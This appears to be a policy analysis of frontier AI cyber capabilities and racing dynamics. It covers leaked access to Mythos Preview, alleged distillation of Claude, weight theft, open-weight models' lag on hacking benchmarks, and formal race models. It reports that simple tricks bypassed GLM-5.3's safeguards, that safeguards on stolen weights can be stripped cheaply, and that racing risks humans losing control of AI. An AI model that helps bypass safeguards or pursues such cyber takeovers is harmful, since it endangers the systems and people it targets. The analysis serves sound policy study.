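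Restricting a model to approved users makes this kind of misuse harder, but outsiders can still get in through someone who has access. A small group began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. The group's members belonged to a private online channel for people seeking information about unreleased models, and they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's others. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the guess drew on information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

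The evidence for this is good, though it all comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access two weeks after the launch. Spies with the same access would not have shown it to a journalist, so their intrusion could have gone unreported.

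The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion.

### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a rival's model, a company needs only to ask it many questions and train its own model on the answers. The new model behaves like the original on the kinds of task in the questions, though its parameters are different. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

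In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
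| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Programming, using tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, using tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests to disguise it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

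A collection on the order of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges can be useful. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples had been enough to pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to far smaller models. Anthropic's list of what the companies wanted includes programming but not hacking, though hacking skill tends to come with programming skill.

Anthropic has its own records of the questions and answers, and it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, so the evidence of copying is fairly strong. But Anthropic can't see what the companies then did with the answers, so it's unclear how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from copying.

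iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an article on a brokerage's website, reports that Moonshot and MiniMax gave no formal reply. A more specific accusation in July drew more of a response. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale to build its new model, Kimi K3.

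Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him joking that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record. His dates seem to leave out an earlier period when Fable 5 was available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how Anthropic shut off everyone's access after the US Commerce Department placed export controls on the model, which by then already topped a public programming ranking.

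The Chinese government also denied the charge. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the Americans had no actual evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also considered the evidence lacking, and that some of them credited Moonshot with technical innovations of its own.

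Distillation may pass on some abilities much better than others. Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the best American models on many general tests but far worse at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that collected Claude's answers would have few advanced hacking examples to train on. If this is right, a developer that sells a filtered model gives rivals less of the model's hacking skill than of its programming skill. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have put less work into hacking, and the model's weak exploit score doesn't show that Moonshot distilled anything.

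### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can remove its safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. In a joint report with another congressional committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one strong open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that anyone who steals the model has fewer dangerous capabilities to unlock. UK AISI tested this in October 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins. It found the method effective, but further training might undo the effect.

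A model's weights take up a lot of space, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a copy would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Sending that much data would take about eight hours at 100 megabytes a second, but 280 days if the developer's computers could send out only 10 gigabytes a day.

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security for model weights. The highest should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND thought reaching it would require more research, including on new hardware. Security this strict also slows a developer's own researchers, who can't use the newest model freely. A developer in a hurry to get a head start therefore has a reason to neglect security, even though it needs that security to keep its lead.

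Someone with permission to use a model's weights can leak them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link on a public forum that let anyone download them. LLaMA was not dangerous by today's standards, but Meta had no way to get the weights back.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and lost a much more dangerous tool, EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows to run commands on a remote machine. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft learned of the flaw, reportedly from the NSA, and released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

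On 12 May 2017 the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The patch had been available for 59 days, but many owners had not installed it. England's health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack. In June another destructive program, NotPetya, spread with the help of the same exploit.

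There is no public sign that North Korea was about to discover the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, so the leak of the NSA's exploit probably gave it the capability much sooner. The NSA had the flaw to itself for years but used that lead for spying, which did little to protect anyone. A careful defender would have told Microsoft as soon as it found the flaw. Losing a model could be worse than losing an exploit, because one patch stops EternalBlue, but someone with a capable model can use it to look for another flaw.

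### What others can learn without the model

Knowledge of how to build a model can spread even if the model itself stays secure. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company didn't publish its training method and hid o1's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests of mathematics and programming.

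DeepSeek had seen that such a model was possible and roughly how it behaved, so it knew the approach was worth funding. It may have had other help, since OpenAI suspected it of distillation. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and described the training method, so others did not have to work it out themselves.

Published methods may also undermine restrictions on specialised tools. In biology, a laboratory might limit who can use an AI tool but publish a paper describing how it works. In October 2026, UK AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. An attacker could use an agent with this ability to get around the restriction.

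Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3, and they trained the first version of Claude just over a year after starting the company. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Some employees take documents as well. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he secretly worked with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Laws against theft can deter people from copying files, but former employees still remember which experiments failed.

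An announcement reveals less than a method does, but others can still learn from it where to put their effort. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers used weaker models to look for the same flaws and found some of them, and Chinese firms decided to build rivals. According to Axios, the Japanese company Sakana AI says it can reach Mythos-level performance by switching between publicly available models. Sakana was promoting a product, so its claim needs independent testing, but an attacker could try the same approach without stealing or copying anything.

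### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most criminals will get an advanced capability when another developer catches up with the leader and publishes its own model's weights. Attackers already use models with published weights. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free hacking tool developed in China and run by a DeepSeek model.

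The delay before open-weight models catch up reflects every route by which the leader's work spreads, as well as the followers' own research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured this delay by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. Epoch AI has made similar estimates for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the delay for hacking from a score that combines several tests.

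| Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests in 2025 | Models released January to September | 6 to 10 | UK AISI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | UK AISI |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | UK AISI |
| A full simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | UK AISI |
| Combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| General ability since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 on average | Epoch AI |

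The full attack was the 32-step takeover of a corporate network. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the lag is longer there because open-weight models in general can look strong but apply their skills less well to new problems. UK AISI is more cautious, because it has only a few simulations of this kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

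Open-weight models are also cheap. One attempt at the corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but V4-Pro did not get as far.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, reached step 11 on average. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need reliability. At that rate, twenty attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success, if nobody noticed the failures and stepped in.

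Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. It scored 32% on the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained the ability to run any command in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

By September the gap had narrowed in this skill too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that Z.ai's new open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself, much as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models as strong as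 Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one arrived in less than four.

The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity, but Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind. The two judgements are compatible, because a model can catch up in one dangerous skill before its average score catches up.

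A few months' difference in lead time matters a great deal to defenders. Large Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days, or 3.6 months, to fix a reported flaw. With a four-month lead, they have less than two weeks to find a flaw and still fix it before the lead ends. With a seven-month lead, they have more than three months. In the discovery-race model, if both sides find flaws at a rate of 0.2 per month, attackers find a given flaw first 46% of the time with the four-month lead and 25% with the seven-month lead. Glasswing's early partners had a little longer, because they started work before the announcement.

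These lags apply to attackers who rely on published models. A state may have better ones that it keeps secret. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China quite possibly had very good private models, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. If he is right, the lag in published models overstates the defenders' head start against China's own hackers.

### Whether attackers would have got there anyway

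Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5. In February 2026, UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both new models beat that trend by a wide margin. UK AISI had six tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The newer version of Mythos Preview was still better than GPT-5.5 at taking over the whole corporate network.

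Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI can't have produced GPT-5.5 by copying a model it first heard about in April. Even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, a model with many of the same abilities would have existed by the end of that month. For a single company deciding whether to hold back, this is strong evidence that the capability was coming regardless of its choice.

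It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if both companies had held back. They compete for the same customers and hire many of the same people, and both were trying to build AI that programs better, which also made it better at hacking. Each may have reached this level in April because it was racing the other. Suppose that, without them, the next developer would have got there a year later. Anthropic could then truthfully say that stopping alone would have delayed the capability by only sixteen days, and OpenAI could say that stopping alone would not have delayed it at all, even though together they would have brought it forward by a year.

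It is harder to tell how the Chinese models gained their capability. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, which should have made it difficult to distil. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed it after about five months, roughly the usual lag behind models that anyone can buy. Z.ai may have needed nothing from Mythos Preview. Or it may have learned enough from other American models, or worked harder at exploits because Anthropic had shown that success was possible.

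If Chinese developers fell further behind when American companies closed fraudulent accounts, or when governments tightened export controls on chips, that would suggest that they depend on American models or hardware. So far the lag has shortened, even though Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude in September 2025. But resellers kept supplying Claude after that, so the ban was a poor test of that dependence.

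### What it costs when attackers get there sooner

Suppose attackers would reach some capability by themselves in month 24, but have it in month 18 because a defender built it in month 12. The defender gets a six-month head start, but exposure to attacks begins six months earlier than it otherwise would have. If attackers would have had the capability in month 18 anyway, the defender's work would not have brought that exposure forward.

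Suppose that attackers with the capability do one unit of harm a month, and that defenders without a head start need a year after the attackers get it to harden their systems as well as defenders with one. If the defender holds back, the attackers get the capability in month 24 and do 12 units of harm by month 36. If the defender builds it, they are active from month 18 to month 36, which is 18 months instead of 12. Building then leaves the public better off only if the head start reduces the monthly harm by more than a third.

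| Attackers' arrival if the defender holds back | Arrival if it builds | Acceleration | Cut in monthly harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | Month 18 | None | 0% |
| Month 20 | Month 18 | 2 months | 14% |
| Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months | 33% |
| Month 30 | Month 18 | 12 months | 50% |

The head start is six months in every row, so its length alone can't show whether building was wise. Mythos Preview probably belongs near the top of the table if Anthropic's choice is considered separately from OpenAI's, but it could belong much lower if the two are considered together. EternalBlue would go below the last row, because North Korea might never have found the flaw without the leak.

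How much a head start reduces harm is also uncertain. Glasswing firms disclosed about twice as many flaws as before, but the number that attackers exploited had not fallen by the time of Mosk's study. In biology, six months might be too short to prepare much of a defence. If a head start reduced the monthly harm by just 10%, building would be worthwhile only if it gave attackers the capability less than about six weeks sooner.

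## When a lead makes a race safer or more dangerous

Premise 4 also depends on how rivals behave when someone else is ahead. Just learning that a defender has a dangerous model may make them hurry and cut back on safety.

### Why one side's protection alarms the other

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell the two apart. A state that builds a fortress becomes safer without threatening its neighbours, because a fortress can't be used to invade. If it builds tanks, its neighbours have to allow for both defence and invasion, because tanks can be used for either.

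| | Outsiders can't tell attack from defence | Outsiders can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous case: a state that wants only safety has to arm as an aggressor would | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors are hard to stop |
| Defence has the advantage | Arming still alarms others, but every state can be fairly secure at once | The safest case |

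A frontier model belongs in the left-hand column because a rival may see a data centre and some test scores but can't tell from them whether the model is being used to repair software or break into it. Even purely defensive use can look threatening, because a country that has fixed its own software can attack other countries' software with less fear that they will do the same in return.

Some of what a defender makes with the model, such as patches, is much less ambiguous than the model itself and also protects people in rival countries. A defender that wants to reassure its rivals can therefore share its patches widely while guarding the model. Project Glasswing did some of this, but Anthropic's call for a "decisive lead" probably alarmed them.

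It is less clear which row AI belongs in, because defence may eventually win in software while attack seems to have the advantage in biology. A growing advantage for attackers also may not always make states worse off. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is far stronger, but their welfare falls and then rises as attack gains ground, so a moderate advantage for attackers can be worse than a large one.

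### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the conflict between safety and speed. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

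A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

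s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = D / e, or complete safety if D is at least e. This matches the paper's result. When D is less than e, the risk of disaster is 1 − D / e.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
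| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the third row, the follower would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, or exactly 0.3 on average, so it stays behind.

A long lead permits caution, as Anthropic argues, but the leader has less room for it if the rival catches up, as in the last row, or becomes more hostile. The leader's own efforts may provoke that hostility. Suppose the leader widens its lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but this alarms the rival and raises the enmity between them, e, from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. A wider lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity it causes.

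More competitors also make the race more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities vary at random. If the gap in capability can be up to twice as large as the gap between full precautions and none, and e is 1, their formula gives an average risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are usually closer together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed.

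A race is also more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. In the same two-team race, the risk is 42% if each team knows both teams' capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. A team that knows it is just behind can tell how little safety it would have to give up to get ahead.

### Rivals that can wait

*Racing to the Precipice* treats the race as a single decision. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can wait and learn. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge grows at random through three levels, and at the third the technology is completely safe. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race, and 0 if it wins.

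An invented example shows when a state that has fallen behind will gamble by deploying now. Suppose a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and losing counts as a harm of e, the level of enmity. If the state waits, it has an 80% chance of losing, so its expected harm is 0.8e. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 59% chance of losing, so its expected harm is 0.11 + 0.59e. Deploying now is better if e is above about 0.52. If the state's technology gave it only a 15% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, waiting would be better at any level of enmity the model allows.

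A lead can make a race more dangerous than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile or very weak laggard cuts corners on safety only if it catches up, whereas a hostile and fairly capable one does so while it is still behind. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The most dangerous lead is one that a rival might close, but only by being reckless. Chinese developers who are a few months behind could be in that position, if they think losing would be bad enough.

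In the model, safety research can also make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above that, a state that is behind holds back. Reducing the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because a state that is behind would no longer hold back. Reducing enmity never had this effect.

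Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. In one equilibrium, the leader uses its lead to pause, but only after taking some of this risk by racing to a chosen distance beyond the safe level. It then waits until safety research or its rival catches up.

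In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far the leader goes beyond the safe level. Two level firms then earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing forever only if the yearly risk of disaster is above

(1 − g) × b

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full racing speed, and b is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits grow by 10% a year, the threshold is 5%. At 4% a year, racing would pay both firms better, although it would bring a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a firm that also cared about everyone else would stop sooner.

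Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. This seems to contradict Armstrong's warning about knowing a rival's position, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time. In a single decision, that knowledge mainly helps a team work out how far to cut its safety. In a longer race, it also lets a firm notice when its rival has stopped holding back, so the rival gains less by cheating.

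### Whether a worse disaster would slow anyone down

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that racers might not stop even if the danger were great. If a disaster harms everyone equally, whoever causes it, its size can have no effect on each side's decision. Suppose that either side's system would carry a 15% risk of disaster, and that a state is certain its rival will deploy. The state faces the same 15% risk whether it goes first or second, so it can only affect who gets the prize. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which both sides deploy despite expecting an overall loss, and finds that the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

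*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. A selfish state does best to pause if the catastrophe is bad enough compared with the prize. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is valid.

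The two papers differ over whether one state's restraint lowers the total risk. If one side's pause calms the other and cuts the risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, the pause can be well worth making. If a disaster is 20 times as bad as victory is good, that ten-point reduction is worth as much as two victories. But the pause gains nothing if the rival would deploy anyway with the same 15% risk.

Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. If the gap is larger, the leader may prefer to pause and the laggard to keep going in the hope of overtaking it. Both sides have more reason to pause if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if they are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

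Tan's model assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. This might be true of a race to a system that would give its owner lasting military dominance, and leaders who merely believe they are in such a race would have the same reason to hurry. It wasn't true of the competition over Mythos Preview, in which OpenAI came a close second and went on selling its own model.

### What the models leave out

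In most of these models, the leader's progress doesn't help the follower, but real followers copy and learn from the leader. If the leader improves by 0.4 and half of that reaches the follower, the lead grows by only 0.2. If all of it does, the leader has brought both sides closer to dangerous systems without gaining any room for caution.

The leader in Armstrong's model also uses its whole lead for safety, because the model gives no extra reward for winning by a wider margin. But a company can use a wider margin to attract customers and investors, and an army can use it to threaten others. If a leader that could win with a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.3 so it can go faster, the risk of disaster is 70%, the same as if it had a much shorter lead.

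A company competing with a Chinese laboratory may also be trying to protect hospitals from criminals, and taking longer over safety could leave those hospitals exposed for longer. But not every precaution slows a company down. Customers want models that follow instructions reliably, so some safety work also improves the product.

The percentages are useful for seeing which changes help and which backfire. They can't serve as forecasts, because the numbers for enmity and capability are not measurements of any actual race.

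### The case against racing for superintelligence

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of the AI.

The risk of losing a race is the weakest reason not to enter one, since a country that stays out can also be overtaken. It becomes a strong reason if racing makes the rival move faster. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has been trying to beat America to superintelligence, but they warn that American talk of a race could push it to start.

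War becomes more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side can overrate its own strength and enter a crisis expecting to win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That fear could make it quicker to strike, even if no AI could actually find them. Rendall and colleagues think most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over it. They are less confident that leaders would hesitate if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

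The third danger is that a race takes time and people away from safety research, encourages secrecy and rewards developers for loosening restraints. The least cautious developer can then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system was safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one made that mistake.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of misalignment is a reason to race, because a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Armstrong's model partly supports him, since a larger lead (D) allows a higher level of safety (s). But Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also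 have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in an administration that seeks "global AI dominance".

They recommend sharing safety research even without a treaty, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford's model suggests that such sharing can increase the danger between states that would otherwise have held back from deploying. Sharing is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter rivals that would deploy anyway, so the proposal suits the race its proposers fear most.

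### Sabotaging the leader

A rival that can't catch up may try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect major powers to threaten any AI project that could give one state dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks on data centres.

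*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such a conflict could escalate. A state might start with cyberattacks or by corrupting a rival's model, then destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Ideally, the threat of these attacks alone would deter each state from projects that might provoke the others.

If this is right, the argument for building first has a serious problem, because a lead that alarms rivals invites an attack that could end it. A plan that relies on a two-year lead over China, for instance, has to allow for what China might do during those two years.

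According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, sabotage works as a deterrent only if each side can see what the other is building and can damage it. The first condition is hard to meet when companies use models privately before announcing them, as Anthropic and its partners did with Mythos Preview.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the threat of attack restrains only leaders who know about it and believe it. They also expect it to be temporary, because progress in hardware and algorithms will keep changing the conditions it depends on. They accept that attacks could escalate into war, but note that an unrestrained race raises that risk too. In their later paper with Rendall, they add that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extraordinarily dangerous.

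A lead can also weaken the deterrent. A model that is very good at finding flaws can help secure the data centres that run it, so a rival's chance of sabotaging them may shrink every month. A rival that expects this has a reason to strike early. The leader's efforts to protect its AI could therefore bring an attack forward, which is Jervis's security dilemma again.

### The German bomb

All these strategies require a state to judge how far along its rivals are. The Manhattan Project, America's programme to build an atomic bomb, is a useful case for checking how well states do this.

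German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build the first bomb. That fear helped persuade the United States to build one and to accept unusual risks. Stafford and colleagues recount that in the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945.

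Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its army gave up hope in 1942 of getting one in time for the war, and its physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did so in December 1942. In late 1944, American investigators read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed, and the first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds after learning that there was no German bomb to beat.

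*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that overestimating a rival can cause a state to put too much into capability and too little into safety. In Armstrong's model, with e = 1 and a true lead of 0.8, the leader could hold the risk of disaster to 20%, but it would accept a risk of 90% if it believed its lead was only 0.1.

The mistake about Germany doesn't make starting the project unreasonable. In 1942 the Americans couldn't check, and even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was a strong reason to act. By the end of 1944 that reason was much weaker, but the project had a huge workforce, a nearly finished weapon and a war with Japan in which to use it.

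American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, so the Manhattan Project itself helped shorten America's lead.

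## What rivals and governments did after Mythos

Theoretical race models predict that one developer's success will make its rivals hurry. Events since 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, can test this prediction.

A programme or budget that did not exist before April, and that its backers justify by pointing to Mythos, would be much better evidence of a change of plan than a product launch billed as a response. A company that was going to launch a bug-finding tool in June anyway can call it an answer to Mythos to get publicity. Training a frontier model also takes months, so any model that came out in May or June was largely under way before the Mythos announcement.

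### April: Chinese companies that had already started

China had reasons to catch up before the Mythos announcement. Two weeks earlier, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, described China's commitment to open-source AI. Most Chinese laboratories published their models' weights and charged far less than foreign competitors. Developers had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Z.ai and MiniMax had sold shares in Hong Kong in January, so they had new investors to satisfy.

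*Claude Mythos*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, collects the first responses. Few commentators doubted Anthropic's claims. The technology outlet GeekPark published an article defending the decision to withhold the model. Its sister publication, Founder Park, compared Anthropic's position to collecting protection money, because the company could warn of a coming danger and then sell the defence against it.

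Founder Park also expected Mythos to slow Chinese laboratories down. It argued that if the leading companies stop selling their best models, followers can't distil them and will struggle even to learn how they work. This is the opposite of the race prediction, and it is a reasonable fear for a company that depends on copying.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC expected Chinese organisations to stay vulnerable for longer and attacks on them to become harder to detect. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same open-source software as everyone else, but no Chinese company could use Mythos Preview to check it. The analysts somewhat overstated the problem, because Chinese users can install published fixes for open-source programs, but they had good reason to worry about software that only Chinese companies make.

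Some Chinese companies already had tools of their own when Mythos Preview was announced. Two days later, on 9 April, Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) opened with an account of Mythos Preview and then presented Tencent's own system of AI agents for finding flaws, which the company can't have built in two days.

The same is true of 360 Security Technology, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* summarises an analysis by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich. 360 said that its AI system had helped it win the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition, and that it had found close to 1,000 flaws. Microsoft credited researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one of the flaws 360 claimed. Benincasa thought the system sped up separate stages of the work but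 did not match the reasoning Anthropic described. News of his analysis had appeared by 24 April, so 360 must have been developing the system well before Mythos Preview became public.

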